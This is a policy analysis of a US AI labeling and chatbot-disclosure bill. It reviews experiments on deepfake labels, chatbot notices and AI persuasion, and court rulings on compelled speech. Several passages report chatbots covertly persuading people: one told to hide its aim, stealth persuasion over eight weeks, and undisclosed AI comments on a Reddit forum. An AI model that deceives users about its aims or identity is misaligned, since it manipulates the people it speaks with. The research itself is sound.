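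By a rough calculation, a platform would have to label more than about 17% of AI fakes for labeling to lower people's average belief in them. On Pawelczyk and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.091, and seeing labels on other posts raised belief in unlabeled images by about 0.019. The threshold is the labeled share c at which the average change in belief, −0.091c + 0.019(1 − c), equals zero.

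In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found that platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of posts. At that rate, labeling would lower average belief in fakes by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Partial labeling might therefore still help a little on average. But the calculation assumes that the effect on unlabeled images stays the same however many labels people see, and that effect could well grow as labels become common. People who want to deceive could also gain even if the average improves, because they can remove the labels from their fakes, and unlabeled fakes would become slightly more believable.

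### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A convincing video may still influence viewers who see and believe a label saying it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, had people watch a fictional official admit to taking a bribe or a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat. Some participants first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video was one. The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason, in the two experiments that compared real and fake versions.

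| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, fake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning greatly reduced the influence of the fake videos, but about half of the viewers still relied on them. Some of these viewers doubted the warning. Yet even among participants who said the video was fake, 45% to 54% used it to conclude that the person was guilty. When the confession in the official's video was obscured, only 10% to 12% of viewers reached that conclusion from what they saw.

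One weakness is that both stories were fictional. Participants may have assumed that a man who confesses to a bribe in a story is meant to be guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each condition in the table.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found similar results in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. They used a deepfake video of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the warning and the video still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some viewers were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and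 this information removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Real politicians may face the same problem. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the reputations of politicians shown in deepfakes.

Some evidence suggests that a thorough correction can undo a deepfake's effects. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade political deepfakes gave people false memories of scandals, though not consistently more often than text did. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards, in much more detail than a short label on a video could, and found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories.

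### Messages that persuade with arguments

A label has even less effect when a message persuades through argument rather than apparent evidence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The shift did not differ significantly between people told that an AI model wrote the message, people told that a human expert wrote it, and people shown no label, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

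In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated labeled text as less accurate, but the label did not significantly change their support for the policy the text described.

Labeling AI-generated content may not change how persuasive it is, but that is not necessarily a failure, since a good argument is still good if AI wrote it. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* connects this finding to the 2023 AI Labeling Act, which covered text. The finding matters less for the new bill, but an AI-generated spokesperson arguing for a policy in a video might be just as persuasive with a label.

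### Sharing, likes and evidence from TikTok

Wittenberg and colleagues found in both their experiments that the "AI-Generated" label hardly affected people's stated willingness to share a post. The estimated reductions were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant. In the first experiment, labels that called the content "Manipulated" or "False" did reduce willingness to share. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found that "AI-generated" labels made people less willing to share headlines.

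The best evidence from a real platform comes from Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), who studied TikTok after it introduced an AI disclosure policy. Their data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with an AI disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*.

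TikTok did not assign the labels at random, so labeled and unlabeled posts may have differed in other ways. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight experiments and found that disclosure reduced engagement in those too. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a similar result for identical content, with the largest drop when the content was labeled as entirely AI-generated.

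These findings do not show that labels stop falsehoods from spreading. Carney and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they think the creator made less effort. They did not find that wariness of artificial content caused it. A label could therefore reduce likes for an honest cartoon as much as for a hoax.

The lost likes do give supporters an argument against voluntary labels, since only creators who admit to using AI lose them. The bill would have the AI tool add the label, so creators would not have to choose between disclosing their use of AI and keeping those likes.

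### Wording, placement and repetition

Labels that suggest deception may work better than labels that only mention AI. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated." In their second, labeling an image as AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But in Germany, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading."

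AI companies could not sensibly label every picture "misleading", because they do not know how customers will use their images. Someone would have to judge whether each post is misleading, which the bill does not ask platforms to do. The bill's label would therefore have to simply state the content's origin, and clear wording would help. In an experiment with 760 people, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did.

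Clear labels would also need to distinguish fully synthetic content from partly altered content. Altay and Gilardi found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole story. A viewer who saw that label on a genuine news photograph with one altered detail could likewise assume that the whole image was synthetic.

People also overlook labels. Wittenberg and colleagues put a label in a small banner below the image, and some participants said they missed it at first glance, even though they had only one post to look at. In discussion groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, many participants had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

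Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, then asked where the picture came from. Many remembered wrongly, including people who thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct them. A screen that covers the picture until the viewer clicks would be harder to miss but would quickly become tiresome on a social media feed.

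Labels might also lose their effect with repetition. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which other kinds of content labels became less effective as people saw more of them. Most AI label experiments last only a few minutes, which is too short to test this. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, labels had less effect when people were reminded about the use of AI before they saw a labeled text. If growing familiarity with AI has the same effect as that reminder, labels could gradually influence belief less.

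The bill could speed this up if AI companies labeled everything to be safe. Most labels would then appear on harmless pictures, and viewers would have good reason to ignore the labels.

### Evidence on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling a true scandal misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The false claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen a video of it. That might change as voters learn how easily AI can fake video.

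A false AI label on a genuine recording could help the person the recording incriminates, even though a politician's denial did not help. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, warning viewers that the official's real confession was a deepfake reduced the share who judged the official guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop for the influencer's real confession was much smaller, from 83.3% to 78.9%, and the groups were small in both cases.

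General warnings carry a similar risk. Telling people that deepfakes exist made them less likely to believe the official's real confession, although it did not make them significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such warnings.

The bill's "good faith effort" duty addresses only part of this problem. The FTC would recommend strategies to platforms, and it could use these experiments to advise them to avoid general warnings, require strong proof before labeling a recording, and correct false labels quickly. But platforms have no control over a politician who denies on television or at a rally that a recording is real.

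The platform could show a genuine recording's provenance if the camera created a provenance record and the person who posted the recording chose to share that record. It is unclear whether voters would trust the record over a politician they already support.

### What surveys can show about a national law

These experiments are good at showing that a label causes a change, because researchers decide at random who sees it. They are less useful for predicting how large the change would be across the country. Participants know they are in a study, and researchers often ask them directly whether a claim is true. Spearing and colleagues expect real warnings to be less effective than theirs, because theirs stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds, while people scrolling through a feed may not look at a label at all.

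Surveys could also miss some benefits, because their posts are chosen in advance and a law might change what people post. If Curtis is right that labels would discourage bad actors, some fakes would never appear, and an experiment that compares labeled and unlabeled fakes would not measure that benefit.

Researchers can get closer to real life with simulated feeds, which record what people click and share. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes both these feeds and experiments on live platforms, where people behave naturally but outside researchers cannot control the system. Only the platforms could easily show labels to a random half of their users for a year. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, urges companies to share more data on how labels affect audiences, and Congress would learn more from such data than from another short survey.

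### Whether people are owed the information anyway

Supporters can reply that people have a right to know what is AI-generated even if labels don't change their beliefs. A voter may want to know that the crowd in a campaign video is synthetic and still vote for the candidate. The experiments suggest that labels serve this purpose well. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said the "AI-Generated" label helped them understand how the image was made much more than the "Misleading" label did, by 0.65 standard deviations.

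People also want AI content to be labeled. After seeing labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 75.7% of participants wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. The Dais' *Human or AI* cites a 2024 survey in which 82% of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media. Sherlock Comms cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 79% of people across 30 countries wanted disclosure of AI use.

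This is a better argument for the bill than Schatz's claim that labels would keep people from being "fooled or scammed." But it depends on viewers understanding what the label means. If they take "AI-generated" to mean "false," and no label to mean "true," even a correct label will encourage them to misjudge whether content is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain to users that an AI label describes only the content's origin.

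## Whether it helps to tell people they are talking to a chatbot

The Senate text would require the same notice for every chatbot, whether it is an assistant that people open on purpose, a customer-service agent they might take for an employee, an automated social media account, or a companion app that someone has used for months. People who open an assistant already know they are talking to a chatbot, while customers and social media readers may not. Users of companion apps usually know too, but some become attached anyway.

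### People who already know

Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a tax form knows that no person is typing the answers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the best test of a notice in that situation. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. About a third saw no notice. Another third saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

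The plain AI notice made no meaningful difference. On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position without a notice and 13.1 points with one. The notice also had little or no effect on how warmly they felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Of the people shown the notice, 97.8% remembered it afterward. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a notice, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the notice gave them almost no new information.

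Revealing the chatbot's aim worked much better. It cut the shift to 6.3 points, and people argued back more and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. But everyone had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment could not show whether a notice would lead people to ignore a chatbot altogether.

A general warning may work nearly as well as revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that companies or others can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the chatbots' influence on political attitudes by 48%, but this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale because the chatbots had not moved people very far to begin with. The warning did not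 significantly reduce trust in AI. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

Warnings may do less when a chatbot argues about facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. The AI was much less persuasive when it had to argue without evidence. These results are encouraging, because a good warning should make people resist manipulation without making them reject sound evidence. But this warning mentioned only persuasion, while Orchinik and Rand's also mentioned selective information, which might explain part of the difference in results.

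The bill requires the plain AI notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but neither kind of warning. Congress could also require operators to disclose when they have instructed a chatbot to promote a product or a political position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such a disclosure to be binding and open to audits because it would depend on what the operator reports.

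Covert persuasion by a chatbot can also last much longer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

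This suggests that covert political persuasion by everyday assistants is a smaller danger than short experiments imply, perhaps because people seldom bring up the topic. The researchers did not compare people who saw an AI notice with people who did not. In any case, the bill's notice would not have revealed the secret, which was the chatbot's aim.

### Customers and voters who think a person is there

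People learn more from a notice when a company gives its chatbot a human name and puts it in the chat window where employees used to answer. The best-known evidence on how a notice affects purchases is from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), which studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Purchase rates fell by about 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call. The calls were scripted and took place years before most people had used a capable chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to what a notice would do today, but it shows why a seller might prefer to leave the notice out.

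Voters can be in the same position as those customers. Campaigns experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade people, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Someone who gets a friendly text about a candidate could easily assume a volunteer wrote it.

Learning the truth might not make that person harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against people's opinions on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to another person. They seemed to think there was little point in arguing with a machine that could not change its mind.

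Other research gives little reason to expect a notice to protect people. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing political view when they thought the message came from AI. PsyPost reports that an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert," which many participants took to mean a human.

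These experiments measured opinions, but a customer may have other reasons to want to know they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who learns that an airline's agent is a chatbot can ask for an employee, or get a promised refund confirmed in writing. A notice is useful for that even if it doesn't change how convincing the chatbot is. But the bill would not require companies to offer a human.

### Why AI persuades so well

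The strongest evidence on how persuasive chatbots have become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

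The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the results cannot show what a notice would do, but they suggest why it might have little effect. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A notice would not reduce the number of claims, but it could help if it led people to check them. Checking would be worthwhile because accurate and inaccurate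 claims were about equally persuasive.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a scam or a request for a donation needs to work only once, so a temporary effect can still do lasting damage.

### Automated accounts on social media

People who read comments on a forum usually assume that other people wrote them. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unauthorized experiment with AI-generated comments on *Change My View*, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment of this kind. A notice would have told readers that the comments were AI-generated, an important fact that they could not easily have found out themselves.

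The bill covers chatbots that post publicly on their own, but it relies on whoever runs the account to add the notice. A business that openly runs an automated account would probably comply, but a covert influence operation would not. Platforms would have no duty to look for machine-written comments. The drafting gap for text-only chatbots could also exempt an account that posted only text.

The notice's placement would matter too. People often read a comment in a thread or a screenshot without opening the account's profile, so a notice on every post would reach far more of them than one on the profile page. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their findings do not apply to social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post, so their results are a weak argument against labeling automated accounts.

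California's narrower bot law, in effect since 2019, prohibits using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law doesn't cover harmless bots, but it requires officials to prove an intent to mislead. Under Schatz's bill, the FTC would only have to show that the notice was missing, although it would need to prove more to obtain a fine.

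### Companion chatbots and repeated reminders

A person who has confided in a companion chatbot for months almost certainly knows it is software, so a single notice on the opening screen would add very little. Some legislators therefore want chatbots to remind people repeatedly, but researchers disagree about whether that would help.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that regular reminders could be ineffective or even harmful. They fear that reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to might feel lonelier each time they were reminded that it was not human.

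Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry about privacy. People may tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a person, so a reminder could encourage more intimate disclosures. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, notes that these conversations lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer.

The most disturbing example in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* is a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case suggests that someone can know a companion is artificial and still be dangerously attached to it, but it does not show that a reminder caused the death. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of reminders depends on what the person is talking about. They do not reject all reminders, and they want research on the best wording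 and timing.

Supporters of reminders can reply that companion apps encourage the attachment. *Tool or Companion?* argues that the warmth and personality designed into chatbots exploit a human tendency to see minds in things, and that treating chatbots as social beings is especially risky for vulnerable people. On that view, a reminder counteracts a false impression that the product creates.

The comfort people get from chatbots, which a reminder might disturb, may also be worth less than it seems. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year college students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an ideal friend or a randomly chosen student. Loneliness fell only among those who texted with another student. Hedrih (2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people seemed more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which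 may have made them lonelier.

Neither study tested reminders, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, so it is uncertain whether reminders reduce emotional dependence, increase it or make no difference. Their objection is much stronger against laws that require frequent interruptions than against Schatz's bill, which requires a notice but no reminders. If the FTC required the notice to stay in view, an unobtrusive line at the top of the screen would probably be less upsetting than a message interrupting a painful conversation.

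### When states require a notice

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In *Common Chatbot Provisions*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) review state and federal proposals on disclosure. Most of these would require a clear notice, but they differ in its timing, format and scope. The table compares Schatz's bill with four state laws as passed in 2025.

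| Law or bill | Chatbots covered | When the notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| AI Labeling Act | All | Not specified |
| California | Companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human; for known minors, always, with reminders at least every three hours |
| New York | AI companions | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
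| Maine | Chatbots used in commerce | When a reasonable consumer might otherwise think it was human |
| Utah | AI used in consumer transactions | When the customer clearly asks; at the start for some high-risk professional services |

Hawaii's legislature also considered a bill in 2026 that would require clear disclosure when people are interacting with AI and stronger safeguards for minors, according to Maui Now's *Bill advances for disclosure and safeguards on conversational AI services in Hawaiʻi*. The report covers the bill's progress but not its enactment.

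Maine's rule and California's rule for adults fit the evidence better than a universal notice, because they apply only where people might mistake a chatbot for a human. They would also partly meet FIRE's objection to blanket chatbot warnings. But companies could argue about whether anyone was likely to be misled, and a universal rule is easier to follow and enforce.

Utah's rule gives people an answer when they want one, but it does not help someone who never thinks to ask. Schatz's bill could require both a notice at the start and an honest answer whenever a user asks. Valerie Foushee's draft House bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require both, plus an hourly notice. A Senate bill on minors, summarized in Legisletter's *S. 4199*, would require a notice at least every 30 minutes.

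There is much less support for any particular interval between notices. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand tested repeated notices, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that users may get used to them. Until researchers compare schedules, the choice between 30 minutes and three hours is largely guesswork.

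## Whether the government may require these labels

No court has ruled on a law like the AI Labeling Act. The closest decisions come from lower courts, and some conflict. The chatbot notice and the hidden data would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The visible label is more likely to be struck down, because it would appear inside films, songs and jokes that people make with AI tools.

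### How courts judge compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, even to state facts, as well as its power to silence them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. Whether such a law survives a challenge depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

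| Test | Typical use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech outside commerce; laws that single out a subject or viewpoint | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other rules on commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without burdening much more speech than necessary |
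| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the Court considers commercial disclosure rules less restrictive than bans because they add information without stopping anyone from speaking.

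*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics tell clients they had no license. That notice was factual, but California had offered only a hypothetical justification and required large type in as many as 13 languages. A true and simple label can therefore fail in court if the problem it addresses is speculative or if it interferes too much with the speaker's own message.

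### Whose statement is the label?

Supporters can argue that a "made with AI" label is a company's factual statement about its own product and the customer does not have to write or say anything.

That argument is harder to defend once the customer publishes the video, because viewers then see a filmmaker's crowd scene or a comedian's fake campaign ad with a notice on it that its creator did not choose. Similarly, if a law made every camera stamp a message on every photograph, photographers could reasonably complain, even though only camera makers had to obey the law.

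The government's power to require the notice depends largely on whether the creator may remove it. Under the tampering ban, an amateur who posts a parody for free probably may, but a satire site that earns money from its posts probably may not. For that site, the bill would work much like a direct order to label its jokes. The site's income would not turn those jokes into commercial speech, since courts fully protect newspapers, books and films sold for profit.

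### The rulings on election deepfakes

California's AB 2839, enacted in 2024, banned distributing deceptive digital media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in an election. It allowed satire only with a label disclosing the manipulation. The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in text at least as large as any other, according to Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*.

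Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody ad, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satire site The Babylon Bee later joined the case. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out elections, punished only negative depictions and treated some speakers better than others. He found that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections but had not shown that defamation law, fact-checking or public education would fail to protect them. He also found phrases such as "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects too vague.

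Mendez rejected the label requirement on separate grounds. He held that strict scrutiny applies to any requirement that compels noncommercial speech, even one meant only to provide transparency. He added that even an accurate and uncontroversial notice is invalid if it is unduly burdensome, and this one would often have filled the screen. He cited an appeals court decision against San Francisco, which had tried to require health warnings covering 20% of soda ads.

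In the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which endorsed Schatz's bill, suggested that the California law might have fared better in court with a smaller label. He said that 20 states had adopted the same core approach, but that the rule on label size was unusual and might have influenced Mendez. The journalist Ashley Belanger reported that Mendez, in his 2024 order, thought a spoken disclosure would not necessarily be unduly burdensome. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told her that a written or spoken label could alter the satire.

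California asked Mendez to save the satire label by removing only the size rule. In the final ruling, he refused, partly because the law would then have required labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes, "rather than broadly requiring materially deceptive content to be labeled." Schatz's bill has that breadth, so its supporters could quote the line, although Mendez was explaining a flaw in California's law and was not approving a broader labeling law.

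A companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, but he relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and did not decide the free-speech question, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. Section 230 is a smaller obstacle for a federal bill because Congress can override its own earlier laws. But Schatz's bill doesn't mention Section 230, so a platform might still invoke it.

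Hawaii, Schatz's home state, lost a similar case. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the state's Act 191, which banned recklessly distributing deceptive election media without a disclaimer. Park followed much of Mendez's reasoning. The state's lawyers had conceded that the law could apply to a direct message seen by one person. Hawaii later agreed to pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by ADF, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

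| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | AI Labeling Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Candidates, officials and voting | Candidates and ballot issues | Any |
| What a reasonable person would believe | The recording is authentic | The person shown really said or did it | AI did not generate it |
| Who adds the label | The person who distributes the content | The person who distributes the content | The AI company |
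| Satire | Legal only with a label | No exception | No exception |
| Who could enforce the labeling rule | Officials and anyone who received the content | Officials, people depicted, candidates and some voter groups | FTC |

Schatz's bill avoids several of these defects. It does not single out politics or negative portrayals, and it would not let strangers sue a comedian over a missing label. But both state laws also applied only to content that a reasonable person would find believable, and the courts still ruled against them. The bill's similar limit would exempt obvious cartoons, which helps show that Congress tried to tailor the law. But the bill would still require labels on the convincing parodies that Mendez and Park protected.

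Other judges do not have to follow either ruling, and Mendez's order protects only the people who sued.

### Rulings on what companies must disclose

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories. A lower court approved this requirement under *Zauderer*, as Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* explains. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects.

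A federal court in New York reached the opposite result in 2026 on the state's law on content moderation policies. It reasoned that the government may typically require businesses to speak truthfully about what they offer, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026). The disagreement might matter little for AI labels, because whether a machine made a picture is much less contentious than what counts as hate speech.

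In the most relevant pending case, *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, Lawfare reported. He thought it probably compelled only commercial speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI, 2026).

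California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a court brief (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Supporters of the law have compared them to ingredient lists and nutrition facts (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

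Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports some lawyers' concern that the decision could reach far beyond training data and nullify other transparency laws, including future ones. The court has not yet issued its opinion, and it could easily decide the case on narrower grounds.

A more useful guide is the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling on California laws that make large companies report greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court applied intermediate scrutiny to reports on a company's own emissions and the energy it buys, and let them continue. It applied strict scrutiny to reports on emissions by suppliers and other third parties, and found that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The rulings were preliminary, but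 the distinction fits the labeling bill well, because an AI company that labels its own system's output is reporting something it did, while a social network that flags a user's video is describing someone else's work.

Even when companies had to report only their own emissions, the court did not accept every reason California gave for the requirement. It rejected the claim that the reports would prevent misleading speech, because the evidence did not show that companies routinely misled people about climate change. Schatz's bill contains no findings about the harm that unlabeled content causes, so Congress would need to gather evidence through hearings or add findings to the text. Commercial warnings can fail this test too. According to DLA Piper (2026), a court blocked Texas food labels in 2026, partly because the state could have run its own advertising campaign instead.

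A court could also reject the sponsors' argument that people have a right to know. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court blocked Vermont's labels for milk from hormone-treated cows, holding that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel speech. But in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), another appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels for meat. Supporters would have a better case if they also argued that labels prevent deception, although experiments suggest that labels reduce belief in fakes only modestly.

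### The chatbot notice and the hidden data

The chatbot notice seems the safest of the four disclosures. It appears on the company's own product and does not alter anyone's film or joke. The Supreme Court also gave it some indirect support in *Riley*, where it said that a state could require professional fundraisers to disclose their professional status. A notice that someone is talking to a machine similarly discloses a fact about the speaker.

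The notice would be harder to defend for bots that sell nothing, such as a parody of a senator run by volunteers. A court might apply strict scrutiny in those cases and ask why the bill covers chatbots that nobody would mistake for a person. A narrower rule like Maine's would largely avoid that objection.

It is uncertain whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does at that early stage of the case. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that algorithms that predict which posts will interest a user are not protected speech, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. Neither ruling would help the government much against a satirist, because people who publish a parody they made with AI are speaking for themselves. Mendez treated Kohls's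 AI-made videos as fully protected.

The hidden data requirement also has a good chance of being upheld. An AI company knows firsthand the facts it would have to record. FIRE objects even to compulsory metadata, and it could point out that the summaries required by AB 2013 are separate from a user's work, while this record would be embedded in it. Still, the burden is light because the record leaves the picture unchanged.

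The bill is easier to defend because it does not require the record to identify the user, and the First Amendment also protects anonymous speech. That defense would weaken if the FTC used the clause on "any other relevant information" to demand details that reveal who made the content.

### The platform's flag

Platforms could argue for strict scrutiny under the reasoning in the climate case, because they would have to make a statement about other people's posts. A judge in Colorado also ruled against a law that would have made platforms warn minors about alleged dangers of social media. AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* concludes that courts will look closely at laws that make platforms deliver government messages they dispute.

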